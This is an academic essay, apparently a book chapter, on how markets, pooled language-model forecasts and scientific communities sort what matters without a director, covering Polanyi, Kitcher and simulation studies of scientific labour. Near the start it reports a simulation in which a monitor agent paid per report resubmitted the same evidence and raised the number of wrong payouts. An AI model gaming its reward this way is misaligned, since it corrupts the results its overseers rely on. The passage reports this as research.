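In a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the pooled forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a crowd of 925 people in a three-month forecasting tournament. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, cite this as evidence that models rival human crowds. But finding no difference does not prove that the two are equal, and those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about how today's models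 compare with people. It does suggest that a forecaster can be useful with nothing at stake.

Models trained on similar text may also make similar mistakes. If the errors of 12 forecasts have equal variance and are uncorrelated, averaging the forecasts reduces the error variance to a twelfth. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.8, averaging leaves 82 percent of the variance. Chen and colleagues propose that a market treat agreement among copies of one model as a single source.

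Chen and colleagues also argue that a market can make it worthwhile to produce new forecasts, whereas a pool only combines existing ones. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's point about paying for information. Chen and colleagues mention a related finding by Lopez-Lira and Tang that GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but that its predictions lost value as more traders adopted language models, since prices already reflect a cheap source of information once enough people use it.

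Chen and colleagues simulated markets on when datasets would be released. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for trading support, a monitor that gathered evidence, and reviews of how contracts should pay out. When the monitor was paid for each report, it submitted the same evidence repeatedly, and the average number of contracts that paid out wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Paying for new evidence avoided this. In six worlds, Anthropic's Claude models traded on behalf of clients. When the monitor's pay depended on new evidence, clients of the stronger model earned 12.5 more units of simulated profit per episode than clients of the weaker one. With payment per report, the gap was 2.9 units, too small to distinguish from chance. The monitor could find useful evidence without caring about it, but somebody had to specify what counted as useful.

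### Who chose the question

Traders and models in all these cases answered a question that someone else had set. The football league fixed the games, the Iowa organisers divided film takings into ranges, and Chen and colleagues' sponsor wanted to know about datasets. Setting the question is less restrictive than assigning induced values, as in the experiments of Smith and of Gode and Sunder, because nobody gave the forecasters a list of relevant facts. The pilot had to realise that a swell was relevant to Friday's ferry, and a model that estimates an election result also has to identify the relevant facts. The successes of play-money markets and pooled models are therefore evidence that a system can find relevant facts without money at risk, and perhaps without any participant that cares about the answer.

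Accurate forecasts are not evidence that a prediction market can find relevant questions, because accuracy scores don't measure whether a different question would have been more useful. A contract needs an outcome that people can check, a date, and an agreed source for settling it, so whoever writes the contract has already largely decided what matters. For example, the people of an island town might forecast the ferry's Friday sailings perfectly for years before anyone asked whether the island needed a bridge.

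Participants have some influence over which questions get good answers. Chen and colleagues note that prediction markets attract little trading except on prominent questions, because people trade on what already holds their attention. Grossman and Stiglitz observe that differences in belief give people a reason to open a new market. But in their example, traders open a futures market in a commodity because they disagree about its future price, and they disagree because they already trade the commodity. A pool of language models has no such trade to prompt a question, and will estimate the chance that the ferry sails only when someone asks.

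## The scientific community as Polanyi described it

Forecasters answer questions that someone else has written down, but scientists also have to find their questions, and almost anything they know may bear on the answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), took the testing of scientific hypotheses as the clearest case of unlimited relevance, in which no rule settles beforehand which facts can count for or against a hypothesis. Botany can bear on astronomy if somebody thinks of a connection. For example, radioactive carbon in old tree rings gives astronomers evidence of outbursts on the Sun from long before the telescope. Fodor added that the support for a hypothesis depends on everything else people believe, for instance on whether accepting it would make their beliefs as a whole simpler.

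Fodor used science as a model for how a single mind forms its beliefs, but it took many people to connect tree rings with the Sun. Their success is harder to explain than the market's. The sardine canner could tell from prices when a distant event mattered to him, but an astronomer has no prices to show him that he should read about trees. The canner's customers also knew whether they liked sardines, whereas scientists have to work out among themselves which questions deserve an answer.

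### A puzzle with many helpers

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, asked in what sense scientists who choose their own problems are cooperating. Women shelling peas together would shell as many if they moved to separate rooms. But if scientists lost contact with one another, each would work for a while on problems suggested by existing results, then run out of good ones. So the scientists must have been coordinating their work without anyone directing them.

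To show how, Polanyi imagines hiring helpers to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work alone hardly works, because if ten helpers split the pieces at random, about nine in ten pairs of adjoining pieces end up with different people. Giving every helper a complete copy and combining the results at the end is little better than relying on the best helper alone. The only good method is to let everyone work on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that each time somebody fits a piece, the rest can look for the next piece that has become possible.

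Polanyi says scientists coordinate by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives, with each adjusting to the others' published results. Nobody knows what the overall result will be, so the work can advance only step by step, and it goes best when the person most competent to take each step takes it. He thinks a group under a single director would do no better than the director alone. That is an exaggeration, since a director could assign each person a part of the problem and leave the rest to them. Polanyi's argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody at the centre can see every opportunity as soon as the people working closest to it.

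The helpers could be machines that compare loose pieces with the edge of the patch. They could find openings without recognizing the picture, and several of them would speed one another up as people do. But a jigsaw manufacturer has cut the pieces so that each fits in one place and has put no useless ones in the box. Scientists face pieces from countless puzzles, many of them not worth finishing, and often disagree about whether two pieces fit. The jigsaw shows how helpers can speed one another up once they know what counts as progress. Polanyi explains how scientists know this by turning to their professional standards.

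### Standards in place of prices

Polanyi borrowed Adam Smith's phrase "an invisible hand" to describe how scientists coordinate, and he regarded the market as a special case of mutual adjustment. Market prices provide the information that people adjust to and a reason to economise. In science, published results provide the information and professional standards provide the reason to economise.

Scientists also need a different kind of information from buyers in a market. The canner did not need to know why tin cost more, but a chemist who learned only that some result had become more important could do little with the news, because a result is useful mainly for its content and the reasons for it. Scientists therefore have to understand a good deal of what they respond to, and they have time to understand only a little of what their colleagues publish.

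According to Polanyi, a scientist tries to get the greatest result from limited ability and equipment, so the best problem is neither too easy nor too hard. He cites the psychologist Kurt Lewin's observation that people never become fully involved in problems at either extreme, and concludes that scientists should pursue the problems that excite them most. They judge how deep or important a problem is mostly by three standards they share with their colleagues.

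The first is plausibility. Referees have to keep out cranks and frauds, but they also reject papers merely because the conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge. Sometimes an implausible paper gets published and scientists ignore it. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy. Polanyi thought this result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them thought the work worth repeating, and in Polanyi's opinion they missed nothing by ignoring it.

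Rayleigh's colleagues dealt with the frame problem by leaving a surprising result unchecked. If physicists repeated every surprising experiment, they would have as little time for anything else as the robot that reviewed all its facts while making tea. But by leaving results unchecked, they will sometimes ignore something true. Polanyi accepts this risk, and one of his own examples illustrates it. He says laboratories would severely discourage any new test of whether living things inherit characteristics that their parents acquired. Biologists have since found that some plants and worms pass on certain acquired changes in how their genes work, though this falls far short of the old theory.

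The second standard is scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance for theory, and the interest of the subject. Physics is strong in accuracy and theoretical importance, while biology makes up for its lower accuracy because living things are more interesting. The third is originality, which Polanyi measures, as patent examiners do, by how much a discovery surprises people who know the field. The discovery of Neptune, for example, was daring and ingenious but had no great importance for theory.

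The standards of plausibility and scientific value encourage researchers to conform, while the standard of originality encourages them to dissent. Colleagues will listen to a researcher only if she agrees with most of what they believe, but they will admire her most if she proves them wrong about something. Polanyi's example is quantum theory, which took eleven years to gain final acceptance after Max Planck discovered it in 1900. Thirty years later, Planck's standing was approaching Newton's. The originality standard rewards people for adding to the list of things worth considering, which the double auction did not do.

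### How specialists form a common opinion

No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but according to Polanyi, each specialist can apply these standards to neighbouring fields as well as their own. An astronomer can assess some physics, a physicist some chemistry, a chemist some physiology, and a physiologist some medicine. Polanyi argues that these overlaps lead the same standards to prevail from astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion is therefore "an opinion not held by any single human mind", and each scientist endorses it mostly at second hand.

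Specialists in neighbouring fields can agree on standards even when those in distant fields do not. Suppose each specialist's standard for a good result is 5 percent less demanding than the previous one's. Nobody will notice the difference between neighbours, but after twenty steps the standard will have fallen by almost two thirds. Something has to compare distant fields directly, such as a university choosing among candidates from several specialities for one vacant chair.

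Polanyi argued that funders should move money and people to the fields where they yield the most merit. If journals in one field accepted much weaker work than journals in others, too much effort was going into that field. He suggested that governments might use the same method to compare public projects that have no price. In his view, Manchester University had followed this principle by appointing the most eminent physicist it could attract. Its chair went in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, all rare subjects at the time.

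In 1945 the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities took almost no notice. Polanyi was a professor of chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there told him about the recommended school of analytical chemistry. He treats the episode as proof that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the way new fields emerge by themselves. The proof is weak, because the Society could only give advice.

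### Intellectual passions

Polanyi described what drives scientists in *Personal Knowledge*, four years before his essay on the republic of science. In one passage, *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* (1958), he recalls how Johannes Kepler announced his third law of planetary motion by declaring he would indulge his "sacred fury". Polanyi gives such feelings a logical function, though most people regard them as a by-product of discovery. Scientists could establish any number of facts, and passion lets them pick out the tiny fraction that are of scientific interest. It also guides their choice of which ideas to uphold despite seemingly contradictory evidence. Without intellectual passions, he writes, enquiry would "spread out into a desert of trivialities".

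Polanyi, who did most to present science as an order without a director, also held that it depends on people who care. If he is right, science is not a precedent for building the same competence from parts that pursue no goals. Without the scientists' passions, publishing and refereeing might continue, but little would be worth publishing.

Polanyi's argument rests partly on the claim that nobody can define scientific beauty dispassionately, so no formal procedure can replace the sense of it. But people and programs can both learn from examples what they cannot define. A program trained on which results scientists took up and which they ignored might pick out interesting new ones fairly well without feeling any excitement. Its values would still be assigned, however, because its standard would come from those scientists' choices.

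Polanyi's account of what passions do raises a deeper difficulty. He insists that passions can be right or wrong, depending on whether a discovery has the quality they respond to. Kepler had been delighted with his earlier idea that the five regular solids determine the spacing of the planets, and that idea was wrong. On this view, excitement detects a quality that a discovery has or lacks regardless of how anyone feels, so something without feelings might detect it too. One can ask how accurate a theory is, or how many separate results it explains, without being fond of it.

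Polanyi's standard also includes the intrinsic interest of a subject. He says that living beings are much more interesting than the inanimate things physicists study, which seems to mean only that they interest people more. Researchers with no concerns might still prefer accurate and general theories, but they would have no reason to study whales rather than gravel if the theories were equally good. So part of Polanyi's standard depends on participants who care about things, but it is less clear that the rest does.

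The caring Polanyi describes also differs from the restaurant owner's need for hake. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* explains that appetites drive individuals to satisfy themselves, while intellectual passions produce results that many people can share. For example, an astronomer doesn't get more food by learning the age of a star. Polanyi saw the beginnings of these passions in chimpanzees, which repeat a newly discovered trick for its own sake. Unlike the enactivists, he doesn't tie everything that matters to a living thing's need to keep itself going.

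Scientists also share many aims, whereas a miller and a baker can trade without sharing any. Polanyi describes scientists as a "Society of Explorers" searching for a hidden reality. They follow a tradition that apprentices have to learn from masters because nobody can fully write down its methods. In Hayek's terms, this makes science a little like an organisation, in which everyone serves one ranking of ends, though in science no manager sets the ranking. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension between science as a traditional community and science as an intellectual marketplace. He thinks Polanyi could combine the two only under particular historical conditions, including the habits of deference that survived in postwar Britain.

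One weakness of science as a precedent is that each scientist already wants something very close to the growth of knowledge as a whole, though nobody intends that growth.

### The dispute over planned science

Polanyi developed these ideas in opposition to a movement for planning science, whose best-known British advocate was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued that society should organise research to meet human needs. Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* describes a 1935 conversation that Polanyi considered decisive, in which the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told him that the pursuit of truth for its own sake was a futile idea. In 1943 a meeting of the Association of Scientific Workers filled a large hall in London and resolved that research would no longer be an end in itself.

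Polanyi replied that planners cannot know which research will be useful. In January 1945 a questioner on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell about the possible technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bombs exploded within months. Einstein could not have had that application in mind forty years earlier, because it depended on a dozen or more later discoveries. Fodor's point about confirmation supports Polanyi, since a planner who could list the research relevant to a practical problem would already have solved much of it. But the bomb came from an enormous project that a government directed towards a single goal. Polanyi allowed that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he deliberately left industrial and government laboratories out of his account. His argument shows that planners predict badly, but not that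 curious scientists, left alone, will come upon what other people need.

Polanyi's gravest example was Soviet genetics. As Hartl recounts, the authorities rejected the established theory of heredity in the 1930s because they considered it inconsistent with Marxism-Leninism, and promoted the views of Trofim Lysenko instead. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, a critic of Lysenko, died in prison. Officials had replaced the scientists' standard of plausibility and decided what was true. Planning of the kind Bernal wanted can be limited to deciding which questions are worth asking. A health ministry, for example, can pay biologists to work on malaria without telling them what to find. Hartl, who is sympathetic to Polanyi, acknowledges that Polanyi's ideal of academic freedom is not necessarily the best alternative even if central planning is untenable, and thinks Polanyi's main conclusions should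 be more moderate.

Other critics ask whose interests the scientists' standards serve. Jarvie (2001), in *Science in a Democratic Republic*, objects that Polanyi's republic is hierarchical, bound to tradition and necessarily conservative, and that it falls short of his own political ideals. Polanyi wanted to exempt academic science from scrutiny by outsiders not competent to judge it. Jarvie answers that science depends on the wider society and can disrupt it, and that science may need democratic criticism and control in the long run.

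This objection resembles the one about the hungry family whose wants do not affect the price of bread. Patients whose disease biochemists find dull have no influence on the standard of scientific merit, even if their taxes pay for the laboratory. Polanyi thought the public shared the scientists' curiosity, and pointed to newspapers' interest in the astronomy of Fred Hoyle and Bernard Lovell. But people can enjoy reading about galaxies and still want more research on their own illness.

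### Whether an experiment can know something

Polanyi described the individual scientist choosing a problem and pursuing it. In experimental particle physics, large collaborations do this together, in experiments that can last up to twenty years. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compares these collaborations to insect colonies in *How Superorganisms Change*. Physics institutes from around the world pool money and people under an informal, non-binding agreement, build a detector several storeys high, and end the collaboration when the work is done. The centre gives few commands. The physicists work at the pace the detector requires and keep one another informed through constant status reports.

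She describes how decisions emerge from this talk. In 1989 the head of online operations at one experiment, a physicist, worried that an ageing computer might not last through the next period of data collection, and tried to get figures from the manufacturer on how the running time of such machines declines with age. The figures would have raised other considerations, such as the data lost to breakdowns, the cost of repairs and the time needed to learn a new system, but would not have settled when to replace the computer. Each answer would have led the physicists to the next question, until one course seemed obvious. They could tell what was relevant because they all wanted the experiment to find its result.

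In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) compares particle physics with molecular biology and concludes that in physics the experiment has replaced the individual as the one who knows. In her view, the experiment has a kind of self-knowledge, which consists of the conversation among its members.

The philosopher Ronald Giere agreed with much of her description. He had observed a particle accelerator at Indiana University, and thought the question of who was gathering the data was badly framed, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and people gathered it together. He called this distributed cognition. But in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, where he discusses the Hubble Space Telescope, Giere (2003) sees no need to add distributed minds or consciousness. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, he argues that only the people in such a system have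 agency. To avoid implying that the whole system knows anything, he suggests impersonal wording such as "this experiment has shown that".

If Knorr Cetina is right, a physics experiment is close to being a unified agent, so it is no longer an example of sorting what matters without one. If Giere is right, only the people in the experiment want or intend anything. His view gives some support to those who hope to build competence from parts without goals, because most of the equipment has no goals and still does a share of the cognitive work. But the physicists built and arranged that equipment for a purpose of their own.

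Giere's position on agency is stronger than Knorr Cetina's. Status reports and shared authorship show how information circulates among people, but Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, points out that Knorr Cetina gives no explicit argument for inferring a collective subject with something like consciousness. Uygun Tunç also rejects Giere's impersonal wording because it leaves open the possibility that nobody learns anything from the most successful collaborations. She proposes that a collaboration produces knowledge that individual scientists can then acquire.

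Uygun Tunç discusses an example by the philosopher Alexander Bird. One researcher establishes that *p* is true, and another establishes that if *p* is true, so is *q*. They never communicate, and an assistant publishes the conclusion *q* by prior arrangement. Bird holds that the team knows *q* although no member does. Uygun Tunç replies that nothing would change if one or both researchers were dead, so it is unclear what makes them a team. The prior arrangement also required someone to see beforehand that the two results belonged together, and the example doesn't explain how they did.

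Knorr Cetina herself notes a limit to the comparison with insects. A honeybee cannot live without its colony, but a physicist can leave a collaboration, perhaps for a better-paid job. Collaborations therefore look after their members' careers. They find dissertation topics for students, and when choosing conference speakers, they consider who needs to be seen to get a job, even if that person did none of the work in the talk.

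## Models of scientists who work for credit

Polanyi held that scientists spread out over good problems because each pursues the problem that excites him most, judged by standards he shares with his colleagues. But people with the same standards may all be excited by the same problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide its members among rival theories or methods, and whether people acting for themselves would ever divide that way. His answer relies on the desire for credit, a less noble motive than Polanyi's passions. Credit is the recognition that peers give for a result, usually for being first.

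### Kitcher's question

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but thirty years later chemists had abandoned the theory. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured it by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch theories as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher calls such a community badly run, because it should have some people working on each theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

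He thinks a stubborn minority can be useful even when the evidence is heavily against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist, but his work benefited geology.

One could reply that a chemist can believe one theory and work on the other. Kitcher answers that if she only wants true beliefs for herself, she has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is false. She gains a reason once she considers what everyone else is doing.

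Kitcher's simplest case concerns a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use X-ray crystallography, which reveals the positions of atoms through the way a crystal scatters X-rays, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a chemist the better chance of success. In one country the chemists are all rational, so they all choose crystallography, and they have not yet found the structure. In a neighbouring country the chemists want only the prize for the discovery. The more of them use a method, the smaller each one's chance of winning the prize with it, so some of them build models.

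### Six chemists and a molecule

Suppose there are six chemists. If *n* of them use crystallography, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If *n* of them build models, that succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra person adds half as much as the one before, and no number of people can raise the chances above 80 and 40 percent. The two methods succeed or fail independently. (Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that they cannot both work.)

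The community fails only if both methods fail. With four crystallographers and two model-builders, crystallography has a 0.75 chance of success and model-building has a 0.3 chance, so the community succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.825.

| Crystallographers | Model-builders | Community succeeds | Credit per crystallographer | Credit per model-builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.7875 | 0.131 | – |
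| 5 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.155 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.825 | 0.188 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.805 | 0.233 | 0.117 |

A chemist who wants to be on the side most likely to find the answer will choose crystallography whatever the others do. Even if the other five were all building models, he would have a 40 percent chance working alone on crystallography and slightly less if he joined them. Six such chemists will therefore all choose crystallography, which is the top row of the table and has the lowest chance of success.

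The last two columns give each chemist's expected credit, assuming, as Kitcher does, that everyone who uses a successful method has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's expected credit is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all six use crystallography, each can expect 0.131. Someone who leaves to build models alone can expect 0.2, so somebody leaves. The remaining five can then expect 0.155 each, and a second person who left would get only 0.15, so nobody follows. The model-builder would get 0.131 by going back, so he stays.

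This split of five crystallographers and one model-builder is the only stable one. Four and two would be slightly better for the community, but either model-builder could then raise his expected credit from 0.15 to 0.155 by returning to crystallography. The credit-seeking chemists still achieve 87 percent of the possible improvement over six crystallographers. Chemists who wanted the community to succeed, no matter who made the discovery, would do better, because one of the five crystallographers would switch to model-building to raise the community's chance of success from 82 to 82.5 percent. Kitcher describes such altruists but considers them an even less lifelike ideal than the usual picture of the rational scientist.

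In this example, the chemists can come close to the best division of effort without caring about the molecule. Six programs that each maximised expected credit would divide the same way. Both cases depend on a prize that goes only to a correct answer, which Kitcher assumes everyone can recognise. Whoever awards the prize therefore controls the standard for a correct answer.

### Where ambition fails

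Kitcher also found that a large community of scientists who work for credit can divide its labor as badly as one whose members care only about the truth. A method may achieve almost nothing until enough people work on it, which Kitcher represents with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose there are 100 chemists, each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential, and only one of the methods can work. At full potential, crystallography has a 50 percent chance of success and model-building 40 percent. If all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.5 percent chance of getting the credit. A chemist who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.3 percent, so nobody leaves.

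If the director of a laboratory leaves and takes nine people with her, their chance of success on Kitcher's curve is 20 percent, or 0.02 each. This is four times what each had before, so others follow. People stop moving when there are 56 crystallographers and 44 model-builders. Both methods then have all the people they need, and the community's chance of success has risen from 50 to 90 percent. Kitcher therefore recommends "a certain amount of local autocracy". Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that communities do not reach a good division of labor through an invisible hand alone, because institutions inside and outside science also affect it.

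The chemists also have to know each method's prospects and how many people are using it. Kitcher admits that this is an idealisation and says that scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded. That may not be enough. If the six chemists believed that model-building was half as promising as it is, the first to switch would expect 0.1 instead of 0.2, and all six would stay with crystallography. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, simulated what happens when such assumptions are weakened. The original results did not hold up, and in some conditions they reversed.

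### Credit for the first discoverer only

The table assumes that if both methods succeed, both groups receive full credit. In science, though, whoever makes a discovery first usually gets the credit, and someone a week away from the same result gets little or nothing. Michael Strevens, also a philosopher, offers an explanation of this priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any scheme of rewards as a way of allocating people and resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this well when society gains little from a second success, such as finding the structure of a molecule again.

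For the six chemists, the best split depends on how much a second success is worth. If it is worth as much as the first, three and three is as good as four and two, because both have 1.05 expected successes. If only the first success counts, four and two is better, because it has a 0.825 chance of at least one success, compared with 0.805 for three and three. So when repeat discoveries are worthless, a community should put more people on the most promising method, and a rule that gives latecomers nothing pushes scientists in that direction.

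In this example, however, it pushes them too far. Suppose that when both methods succeed, each is equally likely to finish first. With five crystallographers and one model-builder, the model-builder's expected credit falls from 0.2 to about 0.12, because he often succeeds but loses the race. He can expect 0.131 if he rejoins the others, so all six end up back on crystallography. He would stay only if he expected to win more than about 56 percent of the races in which both methods succeed. How well the priority rule divides labour therefore depends on how fast the methods are as well as how promising they are.

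The priority rule also assumes that people can tell who was first and give that person the credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021) object that the formal models leave out the social side of assigning credit. If two people make the same discovery, their colleagues may credit the better known one. In the six-chemist model, a chemist who expected to be passed over in this way would value an unpopular method less and might never try it.

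Calling a split good or bad also presupposes a goal. The table scores the community by its chance of finding the structure, the goal Kitcher stipulated. Magnus (2007) argues that we can describe a system as sharing out cognitive work only if we think of it as performing a task, and that Kitcher's account runs into problems because of the function it attributes to science. Kitcher suggests that the goal could come from the scientists, each of whom may intend the whole community to arrive at the truth, in addition to what she wants to know herself. But his egoists don't act on this intention, and if they lack it altogether, the goal belongs to someone else, such as the public that pays for the prize.

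### Searching a landscape of projects

Kitcher's chemists choose between two known methods for answering one question. More often, researchers in a field have related but different aims and can't see in advance which projects will succeed. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented this with a simulated landscape of 101 by 101 patches. Each patch stands for an approach, meaning a question and the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories that a researcher uses to answer it. The height of a patch stands for the importance, or "significance", of what the approach would reveal. Most of the landscape is flat, with two hills.

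Each simulated scientist starts on the flat ground and follows one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope. "Followers" look at the eight patches around them and prefer higher ones that others have already explored. "Mavericks" prefer neighbouring patches that nobody has visited.

The mavericks did far better than the rest. Ten of them found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, while ten followers never did. Populations of 400 mavericks explored 90 percent of the hills' area, against 17 percent for 400 followers. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the area explored rose to 28 percent, a larger increase than they thought the mavericks could have contributed by themselves. They concluded that a few mavericks stimulate the followers. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested the best community would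 have many followers and a few mavericks.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, then looked at the program's code. On flat ground, it left controls motionless 98 percent of the time. Followers were supposed to move to an explored patch if it was higher than their own, but one wrong symbol also let them move to one that was equally high. A follower on flat ground would therefore step onto a new patch, step back to the equally high patch it had just explored, and keep moving between the two forever. This happened to most followers in the original simulations.

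The table compares the original results for ten scientists with the results Alexander and colleagues got using corrected rules. The average times include only runs in which the scientists found both peaks.

| Rule | Found both peaks (original) | Average steps (original) | Found both peaks (corrected) | Average steps (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
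| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks' rule contained no such error, so their lower success rate probably reflects other differences, such as starting the scientists in clusters instead of scattering them. Once the errors are corrected, the mavericks have no advantage over the followers, and the controls, who ignore everyone else, do best.

Alexander and colleagues also counted the followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them. The followers gained nothing from the mavericks, so the mixed community did better only because it had additional, more effective explorers.

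*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language and found that small changes to the agents' rules can matter a great deal. Reproducing the results shows that the program runs as coded, but it doesn't answer Alexander and colleagues, who objected that the code made the followers behave absurdly.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, agrees that the original model fails to show that explorers and followers benefit one another. Taken at face value, it suggests that everyone should explore. She attributes this to implausible choices in the model and builds another landscape on which a mixture of the two does help, but only if scientists can move far enough when they choose a new topic and know something about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the greater the benefit. This agrees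 with Polanyi's claim that specialists coordinate because their fields overlap.

The shape of the landscape also affects whether scientists gain from copying one another. Alexander and colleagues tried landscapes in which a position is a set of beliefs, each of which a scientist either holds or rejects, and the value of one belief can depend on several others. In some of these landscapes, changing a single belief could alter its contribution unpredictably. Scientists there did about as well by themselves as when they copied changes that had helped someone else, because a change that works alongside one person's beliefs may not work alongside another's. Copying helped where similar sets of beliefs had similar values. With 96 beliefs, the value of each depending on four others, scientists who copied needed about 278 steps, against 998 for those who did not. Nobody knows the shape of the landscape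 in a real field, so Alexander and colleagues doubt that models of this kind can show which mixture of scientists is best.

### Where the hills come from

In all of these models, the modellers decide where the high ground is. Weisberg and Muldoon used a bell-shaped formula for each of their two hills and chose its centre, height and spread. They say that the model "makes no commitment about the source of significance judgments". It requires only that everyone in the field would make the same, or nearly the same, judgments.

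The hills therefore have the same role as the values Gode and Sunder assigned to their traders. If the modeller moved a hill from the patches that stand for treating sleeping sickness to those that stand for classifying coat buttons, the mavericks would climb it just as quickly.

The simulated scientists also know the height of a patch as soon as they stand on it, while real scientists usually don't. Rayleigh's readers could see his strange results about hydrogen atoms but still had to decide whether the results mattered. Alexander and colleagues point out that mistakes of this kind could reverse the ranking of the strategies. If someone visits a peak and wrongly reports that there is nothing there, mavericks will avoid it for a long time because it has already been explored.

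Felin and colleagues' objection to modelling a firm as a climber on a landscape also applies to these simulations, because the landscape contains every approach from the beginning. The model would include the tree rings that record solar outbursts only if the modeller had already thought of connecting trees with the Sun. The simulations therefore leave out most of the problem of relevance that Fodor saw in science.

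### Selection for publications

Kitcher's prize goes only to a correct answer, and a patch in the landscape always yields a truth. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath dropped both assumptions in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Their simulated laboratories test hypotheses, publish mostly positive results, and differ in how much effort they put into avoiding errors. Laboratories that publish more have more successors, which inherit their methods with small variations. A careful laboratory makes fewer mistakes but completes fewer studies.

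To illustrate the effect, suppose that one in ten hypotheses is true and that every laboratory detects 80 percent of the true ones. A careful laboratory with a 5 percent false alarm rate tests 100 hypotheses and finds 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones. In the same time, a hasty laboratory with a 20 percent false alarm rate tests 200 and finds 16 real effects and 36 false ones.

| Laboratory | Positive results | Share that are false | Share of laboratories at the start | After one generation | After two |
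|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12.5 | 36% | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Hasty | 52 | 69% | 50% | 81% | 95% |

The last two columns assume that new posts go to students in proportion to their laboratory's positive results. No one in this example cheats or has to decide to be less careful. Students learn their laboratory's methods, and the hasty laboratories train most of the students who get jobs.

Smaldino and McElreath found the same tendency in their simulations, where selection for output led to less effort and more false results. Replication, in which laboratories repeated one another's studies, slowed the decline but did not stop it. They also reviewed 60 years of research on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Power in the behavioural sciences had not improved, although methodologists had repeatedly explained why it should. This fits the model but does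 not confirm it, since habit and the cost of large studies could also explain the lack of progress.

Thomas Morgan and his colleagues used a similar simulation to study the priority rule. As Morgan explained to ASU News in *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), they rewarded success and let selection determine how the simulated scientists behaved. They varied what counted as success, for example by changing how much it mattered to be first. The scientists, who were free to investigate or abandon questions, came to use smaller samples when being first was rewarded much more than being second. A better reward for second place reduced the damage. Some journals had begun to offer "scoop protection", which *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable* describes as letting researchers publish findings identical to ones already in print.

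These models come closer than Kitcher's to describing a community with no goals, because selection operates even if no scientist is trying to get ahead. That selection is efficient, but it favours a high number of publications, which the modellers made the condition for success. Kitcher's egoists could serve the truth because others could check their answers before awarding the prize. Where nobody checks, the same kind of incentive spreads whatever produces publishable results with the least effort.

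Caring about the truth does not solve this problem by itself. A scientist who refuses to cut corners will publish less, so under these rules fewer of her students will get jobs, and fewer scientists in the next generation will work as she does. Her concern for the truth would influence the field if she sat on a hiring committee and read the candidates' papers instead of counting them.

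## How research and invention change with who takes part

In the simulations of scientific communities, the modellers chose what the scientists wanted and what counted as success. Real research offers a rougher test, because nobody assigns people to laboratories at random and the groups researchers compare also differ in other ways. If a system without a director passes on its participants' concerns, changing the participants should change what gets attention, much as swapping the cards did in the four-trader market. Who takes part should matter little if the rules mostly determine what gets attention.

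### Patents for women's health

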